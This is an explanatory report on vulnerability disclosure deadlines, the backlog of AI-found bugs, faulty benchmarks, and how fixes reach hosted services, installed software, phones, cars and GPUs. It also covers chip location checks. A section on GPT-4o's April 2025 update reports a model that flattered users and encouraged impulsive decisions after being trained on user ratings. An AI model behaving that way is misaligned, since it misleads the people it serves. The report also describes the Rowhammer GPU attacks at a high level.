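For five years, Project Zero followed a "90+30" rule. A vendor had 90 days to fix a flaw, and if it met that deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix. In July 2025, Project Zero also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without technical details. Willis, who announced the change, wanted to warn downstream developers early so that they could shorten the delay between an upstream fix and its inclusion in their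 own products.

Google Project Zero ended its 90+30 rule, which kept a flaw's details secret for 30 days after a patch, on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra month of secrecy protects nobody. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Project Zero now publishes the details on a fixed day, whether or not there is a patch. On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also announced shorter deadlines, but kept a delay after the patch.

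| Rule | Time allowed for a fix | When full details appear |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero until November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days after a timely fix, otherwise at the deadline |
| Project Zero now | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | At the deadline |
| Anthropic, for reports before 2027 | 90 days | Generally 45 days after a fix |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | Generally 30 days after a fix |

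Both organizations allow only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

Project Zero's current rule sometimes gives downstream developers more time than the old one. If a vendor fixed a flaw on day 10, Project Zero published the details on day 40 under the old rule, but now it waits until day 90. Downstream developers lose time only if the fix comes after day 60. Once the deadline falls to 30 days, they will nearly always have less time than under the old rule. In the earlier example of a filter fixed on day 10, none of the 30 companies running their own copies had installed the fix by day 30. Half had by day 40, when the details would come out under Anthropic's new rule.

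The two organizations also disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. In Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), Project Zero argues that it shouldn't, because attackers are no more likely to find a more severe flaw. But the expected loss for each day of delay is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, so even if the chance is the same, greater damage justifies a shorter deadline, as in Anthropic's policy. Project Zero's practical argument is better. It reports only substantial flaws, and it now finds too many to keep negotiating over each one.

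The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) adds separate legal duties. It covers most software and hardware products, but not most services that run purely online. Under its timetable, reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more information within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. It must also inform affected users. These duties don't cover a flaw that nobody has exploited. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maker, but this rule doesn't require anyone to tell the component's other users.

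### Early notice and the risk of leaks

OpenAI has proposed a way to tell some of those users before the public. It drew on the response to two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. According to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, the plan has five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and test a fix.
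2. Selected organizations get early notice so that they can prepare their own fixes or block attacks.
3. Governments join the response.
4. Maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators once the fix and publication plans are settled.
5. After the fix is out, responders publish guidance and help people install it.

The plan has no fixed deadline. Maintainers decide which organizations to tell early based on how well each can protect others, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep a secret. They give each organization only the information it needs. For example, a hosting company might need enough to block an attack, but not a program that carries one out.

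Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties during an embargo, because it found that sharing led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know. If each organization independently has a 1% chance of leaking, telling the ten device manufacturers in the filter example gives about a 10% chance of a leak, and also telling the 30 companies with installed copies raises it to 33%. It would make sense to tell the manufacturers first because they need the most time.

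The PHP embargo failed near the end. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that information came out on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and PHP's maintainers brought the fix forward to 21 October. Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026) reports that many websites went offline as a precaution. Even so, the flaws had stayed secret for about ten weeks, long enough for the maintainers to finish the fix.

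Project Zero's public notices don't favor particular companies, but they contain too little information for anyone to prepare a fix. They may also help attackers more than Willis expected in 2025. OpenAI warns that even limited details can reveal a vulnerability. An attacker with a good AI model might need only the name of a small library to know where to search. A notice about a large product gives attackers little new information if researchers already find several flaws in it each week.

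### Whether 90 days is now too long

The case for shorter deadlines depends mainly on how often different people find the same flaw. Under Rescorla's condition, described earlier, disclosure is more worthwhile if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, and AI has probably made this more likely. Anthropic reports more rediscovery but gives no rate. Google receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), Linux kernel creator Linus Torvalds complains that different people keep finding the same bugs with the same tools. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security company Wiz independently found both PHP flaws.

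The direction of the change seems clear, but its size doesn't, and none of this shows how often attackers find a flaw during its embargo. Google's duplicate reports could have increased partly because people send more reports of every kind, and researchers who run the same tools on the same products may duplicate one another's findings more often than attackers' findings.

The PHP case also shows why maintainers want more time. A researcher found the first exploitable flaw on 11 August, and the fix came out 71 days later because it required major changes to PHP's engine. A 30-day or 60-day deadline starting that day would have expired before the fix. Anthropic's policy allows more time for unusually complex repairs. Project Zero also allows exceptions but has granted them only five times in 12 years.

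Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline could make them fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will eventually burn out and give up.

Deadlines work best when a vendor has enough engineers but has given them other work. They do much less for volunteers who already have more reports than they can read. In the simplified model, a maintainer who bears only a sixteenth of users' losses, instead of a quarter, won't finish before day 114, however short the deadline. Helping such maintainers with the repair is more useful. Anthropic includes a proposed patch where it can and tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project.

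Fixes show some signs of catching up. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026) reports that one part of the Linux kernel now receives more AI-written fixes than bug reports, though Torvalds thinks most other parts haven't reached that point.

A 90-day disclosure deadline is probably too long for a flaw that public AI models can find and a few lines of code can fix, while 30 days is too short for one that needs a redesign or separate repairs in many products. Anthropic's new policy sets a short standard deadline and allows extensions for maintainers who are making progress. This approach suits the range of flaws better than a single fixed deadline, but it requires more of the negotiation that Project Zero is trying to avoid.

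### 5,087 reports and 629 known fixes

As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, according to the company's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of those, or 12%.

The figure of 5,087 includes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without the outside review, so some may be false alarms. Only 1,862 of the confirmed findings had gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 were probably duplicates of known bugs, but Anthropic acknowledges that it hadn't yet reported many real ones because it lacked the capacity. Maintainers couldn't begin fixing those, and no deadline had started.

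Patrick Garrity, an analyst at the vulnerability intelligence company VulnCheck, is more critical. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that he found only 217 fixed vulnerabilities in Anthropic's public ledger, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since his September analysis, but only 15 had been marked as fixed in that time. Maintainers have never seen most of the 37,966 candidates he compares the 217 fixes with, so the comparison is a poor measure of how maintainers respond to reports. By his count, the fixes come to about 4% of the findings reported to maintainers, and by Anthropic's about 12%. Both figures should rise as maintainers get to the newest reports.

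Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that 94% of the reviewed findings were valid. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The rate can therefore be high even if many of the reports aren't useful to maintainers.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low in severity. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) quotes him as saying in April that curl was getting a growing number of very good AI-assisted reports.

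Anthropic blames the backlog on the limited number of people who can check its findings. In October, it launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Garrity objects that this moves the work onto the people the project was supposed to help. The scanner does at least require their consent, and Anthropic's disclosure deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed.

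Anthropic also hadn't enforced its own 90-day deadline for some serious flaws, and in November it gave the maintainers another 30 days before publication. That was considerate, but maintainers have less reason to hurry if they don't expect a deadline to be enforced.

GitHub and Microsoft have the finders do more of the work. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Strict filtering can discard real flaws, but it saves maintainers from reading thousands of reports. Others send fixes with their findings. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that it and its partners proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects in the first week of OpenAI's Patch the Planet program.

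### Mistakes in benchmarks

A wrong answer key is no use to attackers, so people who use the benchmark to compare models are usually better off knowing about it immediately. But a detailed explanation of each faulty task can reveal the right answers, and future models may train on it. A grader that a model can trick is closer to an ordinary vulnerability, because publishing how to trick it could help someone get an undeserved score.

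Auditors can publish some information at once and keep the rest private. The public notice could give the benchmark's name and version, the number of faulty tasks, and whether the faults make scores too high or too low. Auditors could send the full explanations in confidence to the maintainers and to developers who have published scores. A list of the faulty tasks' IDs lets anyone with task-by-task results recalculate a score and reveals little about the answers. OpenAI didn't publish such a list for SWE-Bench Pro.

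An auditor who keeps the details private can still prove later that they haven't changed. Anthropic publishes a hash of each vulnerability report before revealing its contents, and once the report is public, anyone can check it against the hash. The same method would work for a list of faulty tasks. If the list is short, the auditor should add random text before computing the hash, because otherwise someone could hash every possible short list and look for a match.

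Correcting a benchmark doesn't correct scores already published. The maintainers have no list of everyone who used it, so they have to search papers and model announcements to find them. They should first contact developers whose scores were close to a release threshold, since even a small correction could reverse the result.

There are three main ways to deal with the old scores:

| Remedy | When it works | Main drawback |
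|---|---|---|
| Rescoring stored answers | The mistake is in the answer key, tests or parser, and developers kept the models' answers | It can't show how models would have responded to a clearer instruction |
| Releasing a new version | Enough of the tasks are sound or repairable | Old and new scores aren't comparable unless someone runs the old models again |
| Retiring the benchmark | Faults or leaked answers affect too much of it | Old scores remain in circulation, and the replacement may have faults of its own |

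Rescoring, as in the CodeAssay audit, is the cheapest option because nobody has to run the models again. It wouldn't have been enough for the SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose instructions omitted a requirement, because models have to attempt those again with the new instructions. That is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model.

Retiring a flawed benchmark avoids having to repair it, but the replacement may be flawed too, as happened when OpenAI replaced SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro. Whichever remedy the maintainers choose, developers should publish the versions of the benchmark, test harness and grader with every score, so that readers can tell whether a later correction applies to that score.

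## Fixing a hosted service and fixing hardware in the field

A fix for a shared flaw protects people only once it runs on the machines they rely on. The vendor of a hosted filter can deploy a fix in an afternoon, while a fault in a chip may remain until someone throws the chip away. The table compares five kinds of component by who has to act, how to check the fix, and whether the fix can be undone if it makes things worse.

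| Where the flaw is | Who must act | How to check the fix | Going back to the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model or filter | The provider | Customers can test only its behavior | Only the provider can do it |
| Installed library | Every operator | The version number, then the operator's own tests | The operator reinstalls the old version |
| Downloaded model weights | Every operator, and anyone who fine-tuned a copy | A hash identifies the file, and tests show how it behaves | Easy if the operator kept the old file |
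| Devices updated over a network | The device maker, and often each owner | Devices that connect can report their version | Many devices refuse older software |
| The chip itself | The chip maker can offer only workarounds, which owners must apply | Often only by repeating the attack | Owners can reverse a setting but not a redesign |

### Four days with a flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, it was clear that there was a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model in every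 conversation), which reduced much of the harm. On Monday, it began moving everyone back to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The sycophancy episode lasted less than a week, and users didn't have to install anything, but they also couldn't have gone back to the old version on their own.

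OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it. But one change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating, so a model trained to please users would naturally do well. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted its measurements over the testers' impressions. It now promises to block releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

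The rollback restored the old model, but it couldn't undo any advice that people had already acted on.

### Installed software: 19% or 84% still exposed after 90 days

Operators of installed software take much longer to fix flaws, but estimates vary widely. Kumari reports in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* that IBM and Red Hat cited two in October 2026. One was an average of 54.81 days to fix serious flaws. The other was a half-life of 358 days for flaws in third-party code, meaning that operators take that long to fix half of them.

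The shorter figure is from Edgescan's *2026 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2026). Edgescan, a security testing company, measured the time from first detection to confirmed repair for serious flaws in its customers' web applications and programming interfaces. The average excludes unfixed flaws, which at large companies make up 37% of those found in a year.

The longer figure, from Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), does account for open flaws. It also includes minor flaws, which operators have less reason to fix quickly. Neither company measured guard models or other safety components.

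To compare the two, suppose that operators are equally likely to fix a flaw on any day, however old it is. The share of flaws still open then decays exponentially. After t days it is

e^(−t/m) for a mean of m days, or 2^(−t/h) for a half-life of h days

Edgescan's mean corresponds to a half-life of 38 days, about a ninth of Veracode's. After 90 days, 19% of systems would still have the flaw at Edgescan's rate and 84% at Veracode's.

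In the earlier example, 100 products used one filter, 30 of them as installed copies, and the vendor released a fix on day 10. The table applies both rates to those 30 copies:

| Installed copies still exposed | At Edgescan's rate | At Veracode's rate | In the original example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 40 | 17 | 28 | 15 |
| Day 100 | 6 | 25 | 5 |
| Day 365 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Total exposure in the year | 1,900 product-days | 8,000 product-days | 3,425 product-days |

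The original example was therefore somewhat optimistic. Even at Edgescan's rate, the total exposure of the 30 installed copies is three times the 600 product-days for the 60 hosted products.

Exponential decay also underestimates how many flaws stay unfixed for years. At Veracode's half-life, 24% of flaws would remain after two years and 3% after five, but Veracode found 31% and 8%. Operators fixed about half of the flaws in the first year, but only 37% of the rest in the second. A flaw that has survived for a year is often in a system that nobody maintains, like those of the five operators in the example who never update.

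### Why a finished fix goes unused

*Unapplied Patches Drive Majority of Open Source Breaches* (Security Today, 2026) describes a survey by TuxCare, which sells patching services. Among organizations that had had an incident involving open-source software, 61.4% said a patch was available at the time.

Installing a fix takes work. Veracode points out that updating a transitive dependency can break the library that loads it, so developers may have to rewrite code before they can install the fix. IBM and Red Hat estimated the cost of fixing a hypothetical flaw in JAXB, a tool that Java programs use to exchange data. About 285,000 applications might need the fix, and each would take 20 hours and cost $2,500, for a total of $712.5 million. Companies could share some of that work by reusing one another's fixes, but each would still have to test its own application.

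Sometimes operators have no fix to install, even though the maintainers have written one. In Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, describes projects whose maintainers repaired a vulnerability in their main code but never copied the repair into the version that people use. He says his scans have found thousands of such gaps. Maintainers usually know that the change fixes a vulnerability, and many label it as one, in labels that attackers can also read. They miss the copying step because they do it by hand or because their automation doesn't work.

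Downloaded model weights are probably replaced even more slowly. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that developers change the models in their projects about a third as often as the libraries. If they also replaced flawed weights at a third of Veracode's rate, 94% of copies would still have the flaw after 90 days. That is only a guess, since nobody seems to have measured it. But going back to the old weights is easy, because the old file works exactly as before.

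### Phones and cars

A device maker can update a whole fleet quickly if it also owns the devices. In June 2024, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software in 672 cars after an empty one drove into a utility pole in Phoenix. Waymo owned all 672 and updated them itself.

Cars that belong to customers are harder to fix. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the fix over the air, so owners didn't have to visit a garage. But the following April, after crashes involving updated cars, the US road safety regulator began investigating whether the fix was adequate. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Even if most cars had installed the update, that would have been poor evidence that they were safer.

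Phone updates tend to spread more slowly when more companies are involved. Apple makes both the iPhone and its software, and reported that 68% of iPhones were running iOS 18 in January 2025, four months after its release. Google's Android reaches most users through other phone makers. According to Google's figures for April 2025, fewer than 5% of devices were running Android 15, about seven months after Google published the code. These figures are for whole new versions of an operating system, but a small security fix can spread faster.

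### From Arm to the owner of a phone

Arm designs graphics processors called Mali and writes the drivers, the software that lets a phone use them. Samsung, MediaTek and Google build the design into their own chips, phone makers put the chips into phones, and owners install whatever updates the phone makers send.

In June and July 2022, Google Project Zero reported several flaws in Arm's Mali driver. A malicious app could have used them to take full control of a phone. Arm fixed the flaws in July and August and published the corrected code. Packet Storm reports that months later, every Mali phone Project Zero tested was still vulnerable, and no phone maker's security bulletin mentioned the problem. Google, whose Pixel phones use Mali, was one of the slow companies. It replied that it was still testing Arm's fix and would deliver it within weeks.

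The whole delay at that point was an upstream patch gap. Owners who installed every update on the day it arrived were as exposed as everyone else, while attackers could read the corrected code and work out what had been wrong. Willis later tried to shorten this gap with Project Zero's early public notices.

AI servers have similar chains. In May 2026, NVIDIA published a notice about a serious flaw in its graphics drivers. The forum post *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)* comes from a company that runs NVIDIA chips in Dell servers for a financial customer. The servers have no outside connection, so nothing updates automatically. Dell told the company to ask NVIDIA, but the company had no support contract with NVIDIA, so it asked on a public forum whether it needed the patch at all.

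### Faults that no update can remove

Arm's flaws were in software, so new software could fix them, but some faults are in the physics of the chip. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. In an effect called *Rowhammer*, repeatedly reading one row of memory can disturb the charge in nearby rows and flip bits there.

*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate a Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. The researchers' program shared the card with an image classifier and had no access to the classifier's data. By flipping a single bit in one of the classifier's weights, the program reduced its accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. A guard model running on a shared card could fail in the same way, and every product using that copy of the model would lose its filter.

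NVIDIA couldn't send out better memory. It recommended that owners turn on *error-correcting code* (ECC), which stores extra bits and uses them to repair any single flipped bit. This blocked the attack at a price:

| Cost of turning on ECC on the A6000 | |
|---|---|
| Memory | About 6.5% |
| Memory bandwidth | Up to 12% |
| Speed of machine-learning programs | 3% to 10% |

A company with 1,000 such cards would need roughly 30 to 110 more to do the same work. ECC is off by default, so every owner had to hear of the problem, decide that safety was worth the lost performance and change the setting.

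A year later the workaround failed as well. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that causes 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier ones, enough to produce double and triple errors that ECC can't repair. With ECC on, the attack could crash an A6000 about once an hour. If each restart takes 18 minutes, the card is out of action for more than a fifth of the day. The researchers also used the errors to take over the host computer.

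Some users could not turn on ECC. Lin and colleagues rented three of the four card models in their study from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn it on, so they showed the takeover working with ECC enabled only on the fourth, the A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly states that it worked with ECC enabled on all four.

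They reported the problem to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it secret until 25 August. In those four months, NVIDIA could prepare only advice. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, passed on the advice to its members to turn on ECC, restrict the card's access to the main computer's memory, watch for unusual numbers of errors and review who shares cards with whom. OSG warned that a new driver alone would not fully solve the problem. The flaw has no entry in the main public list of vulnerabilities, so tools that check a company's equipment against that list wouldn't raise an alert. OSG's members had to look up which cards and memory types they owned.

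Giving each customer a separate card stops customers from attacking one another, but The Next Web notes that this undermines the business of cloud companies that rent out shared cards. A separate card also doesn't protect an owner who runs untrusted programs on it.

The remaining option is to replace the hardware, and according to The Next Web, the researchers see no complete fix without doing so. Their attack didn't flip bits on the cards they tested that had newer or different kinds of memory, but a better attack might, just as *GPUThor* succeeded where *GPUHammer* had failed. Replacing a card with another of the same model doesn't help. Lin and colleagues also warn that dishonest owners could use the attack to make a card report itself as defective and claim a free replacement.

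### Building location checks into chips

The Chip Security Act, which US lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require companies to verify where advanced AI chips are, so that the government could find out if someone had smuggled them into China. In March 2026, a House committee approved a bill requiring location checks, as El Español reports in *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

The best-known method measures delay. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a server at a known location sends a signal and the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A smuggler can't speed up the reply, so a fast one proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may mean only that the network is busy. The check also depends on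 the chip's secret key staying inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could send the reply from another country.

Supporters argue that ordinary enforcement can't keep up with smuggling. Smugglers often buy chips legally through a shell company in a third country, relabel them and ship them on. The US export-control agency has few inspectors. Prosecutors recently accused a man of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with papers that listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations.

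In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Nvidia has also described smuggling as negligible compared with the computing power China already has. But according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do what the Act requires. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

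The technical objection became harder to defend on 30 November 2026. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tool Fleet Intelligence, which checks the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, but only for customers that agreed to use it, and a smuggler wouldn't agree.

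### Updates for an owner who doesn't want them

If researchers found a way to fool the location check, the chip maker would write new firmware (the software stored on the device to control the chip) and sign it with a secret key. Each chip would hold a matching public key and refuse any firmware without a valid signature. The update would then pass from the chip maker to server makers and data centers, much as Arm's driver fixes passed to phone makers.

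In the earlier cases, owners were slow to update because updating was inconvenient. But an owner of smuggled chips gains from the flaw and will refuse the fix. Nvidia originally planned its location feature as an optional update that customers would install themselves, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. An optional update is a reasonable way to deliver a monitoring tool but a poor way to repair a security mechanism on smuggled chips.

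A chip that worked only with permission would solve this problem. The Chip Security Act would reveal where chips are but wouldn't disable them. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to have a license to run and to check it before connecting.

The law's designers would then have to decide whether a chip keeps running when it is offline. Letting it run would allow smugglers to get around the law by unplugging the cable, but stopping it would also shut down legitimate systems like the financial customer's isolated servers. A compromise would be to issue fixed-term licenses that operators can carry in on a disk. With a 90-day license, a stolen chip would run for at most 90 days, while the isolated site would have to bring in new licenses at least four times a year. The issuer could also renew licenses only for chips with the latest firmware. No chip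 would then run with a fixable flaw for much more than 90 days after the fix, whereas at Veracode's rate 84% of systems would still be exposed at that point.

But whoever issues the licenses could also stop every chip that depends on them. The US government could use this power against a rival or in a trade dispute with an ally. Kellerman asks in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* whether the rest of the world can accept such a risk. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies having. A thief with the signing key could do the same damage, and checking the signature would not reveal the forgery. The malicious LiteLLM release also carried a valid signature. Even an accidental failure, such as a broken license server, could stop data centers around the world.

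To reduce these risks, the chip could require signatures from two or more independent organizations, and it could slow down at first instead of stopping, so that operators have time to object. Designers could also put the check in fixed circuits that no update can change. That would protect owners from a malicious update, but a flaw in the circuits would be as permanent as the A6000's memory. No design fully removes this trade-off, because makers who can repair a function remotely can also misuse it remotely.

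### Whether central patching is safer

A hosted service can spread a bad update as widely as a good one, which reduces its apparent advantage over hardware in the field. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the Windows computers it protects, and about 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many of the crashed ones couldn't start properly to download the correction. Technicians had to repair them one at a time, often in person.

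Some customers had set CrowdStrike's program to stay one or two versions behind to avoid this kind of accident. The setting didn't help because it applied only to the program, and the fault was in a data file that the company sent to everyone at once.

Whether customers are better off with a central vendor or updating by themselves depends on how often the vendor sends out bad updates and how much harm those updates do. In the 100-product example, hosted products had the flaw for 10 days and installed copies for an average of 114, so hosting avoided 104 days of exposure. Suppose a bad update lasts four days, as OpenAI's did. If a day with the bad update is as harmful as a day with the original flaw, the vendor would have to send out 26 bad updates for each good fix to cancel the benefit. If it is 100 times as harmful, as it might be when a hospital's computers stop working, about one bad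 update for every four fixes would cancel it.

Few vendors are that careless, so central patching is usually safer on average. The calculation slightly understates the safety of central patching, because it assumes that people who install their own copies never get the bad update. However, it also leaves out the extra harm when everyone fails on the same day and has no alternative. For a service that hospitals and airlines all use, that extra harm could matter more than the average.

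Central updates can also do damage that neither the provider nor its customers notice. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a well-known early example, in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months. Customers had no public list of changes and couldn't select the earlier version. OpenAI didn't announce its April 2025 update in advance either, because it expected the effect to be subtle.

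### Staged release

The usual protection is to give an update to a small group first and wait. This limits the damage from a bad update but leaves everyone else with the old flaw for longer. Suppose the old flaw costs each product s a day, and a faulty update would cost it L. If the update has a chance p of being faulty and the trial has a chance q of revealing this, a trial of d days is worthwhile when

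ds < pqL

For example, if p is 1%, q is 80% and L is $500,000, the right side is $4,000. If the old flaw costs $1,000 a day, the vendor can wait up to four days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw and it costs $20,000 a day, the trial should last less than five hours.

A short trial is enough to catch a crash. Testing CrowdStrike's update on a few thousand computers for even an hour would probably have stopped it, and the company has since introduced staged releases for such files. Changes in a model's behavior take longer to recognize. OpenAI needed two days after the full release to recognize one, even with far more users than in its trial.

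The size of the trial group affects q. If a fault harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including anyone it harms, while a trial with 50,000 has a 99% chance. The trial must also measure the right thing. OpenAI's trial might have missed the problem with any number of users, because users gave the flattering model good ratings.

### Rollback and version pinning

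A *rollback* returns a system to its earlier version, which brings back any flaw that the update fixed. If a new filter blocks legitimate requests, the vendor can roll back only the part causing the problem or make a quick partial repair, as OpenAI did with its system prompt. Devices need to recover without help, so some keep two copies of their software and return to the old one if the new one fails to start. But a device that accepts any old version lets an attacker reinstall one with a known flaw, so makers often block versions older than a certain date.

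*Pinning* means staying on a chosen version until the customer has tested the next one. It works well for libraries and downloaded weights because the customer has a copy. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a customer can't enforce a pin on a hosted model. The provider controls the versions, and the customer usually can't get the weights. They suggest contracts in which the provider commits to a specific version and gives cryptographic proof of what it is serving.

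Pinning also brings back the slow updates that hosting was supposed to avoid. If all 60 hosted customers in the example pinned the old filter and updated at Veracode's rate, 50 of them would still have the flaw 90 days after the fix. A vendor can limit the delay by announcing in advance when support for each version will end, and by reserving the right to push urgent security fixes to everyone after a short trial.

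Customers who can't pin a version can at least watch for changes. A company could send the same 1,000 harmful test requests to its hosted filter every day. If the filter normally misses 50 and one day misses 80, the increase is very unlikely to be chance, and the company can ask the vendor what changed before its users find out.
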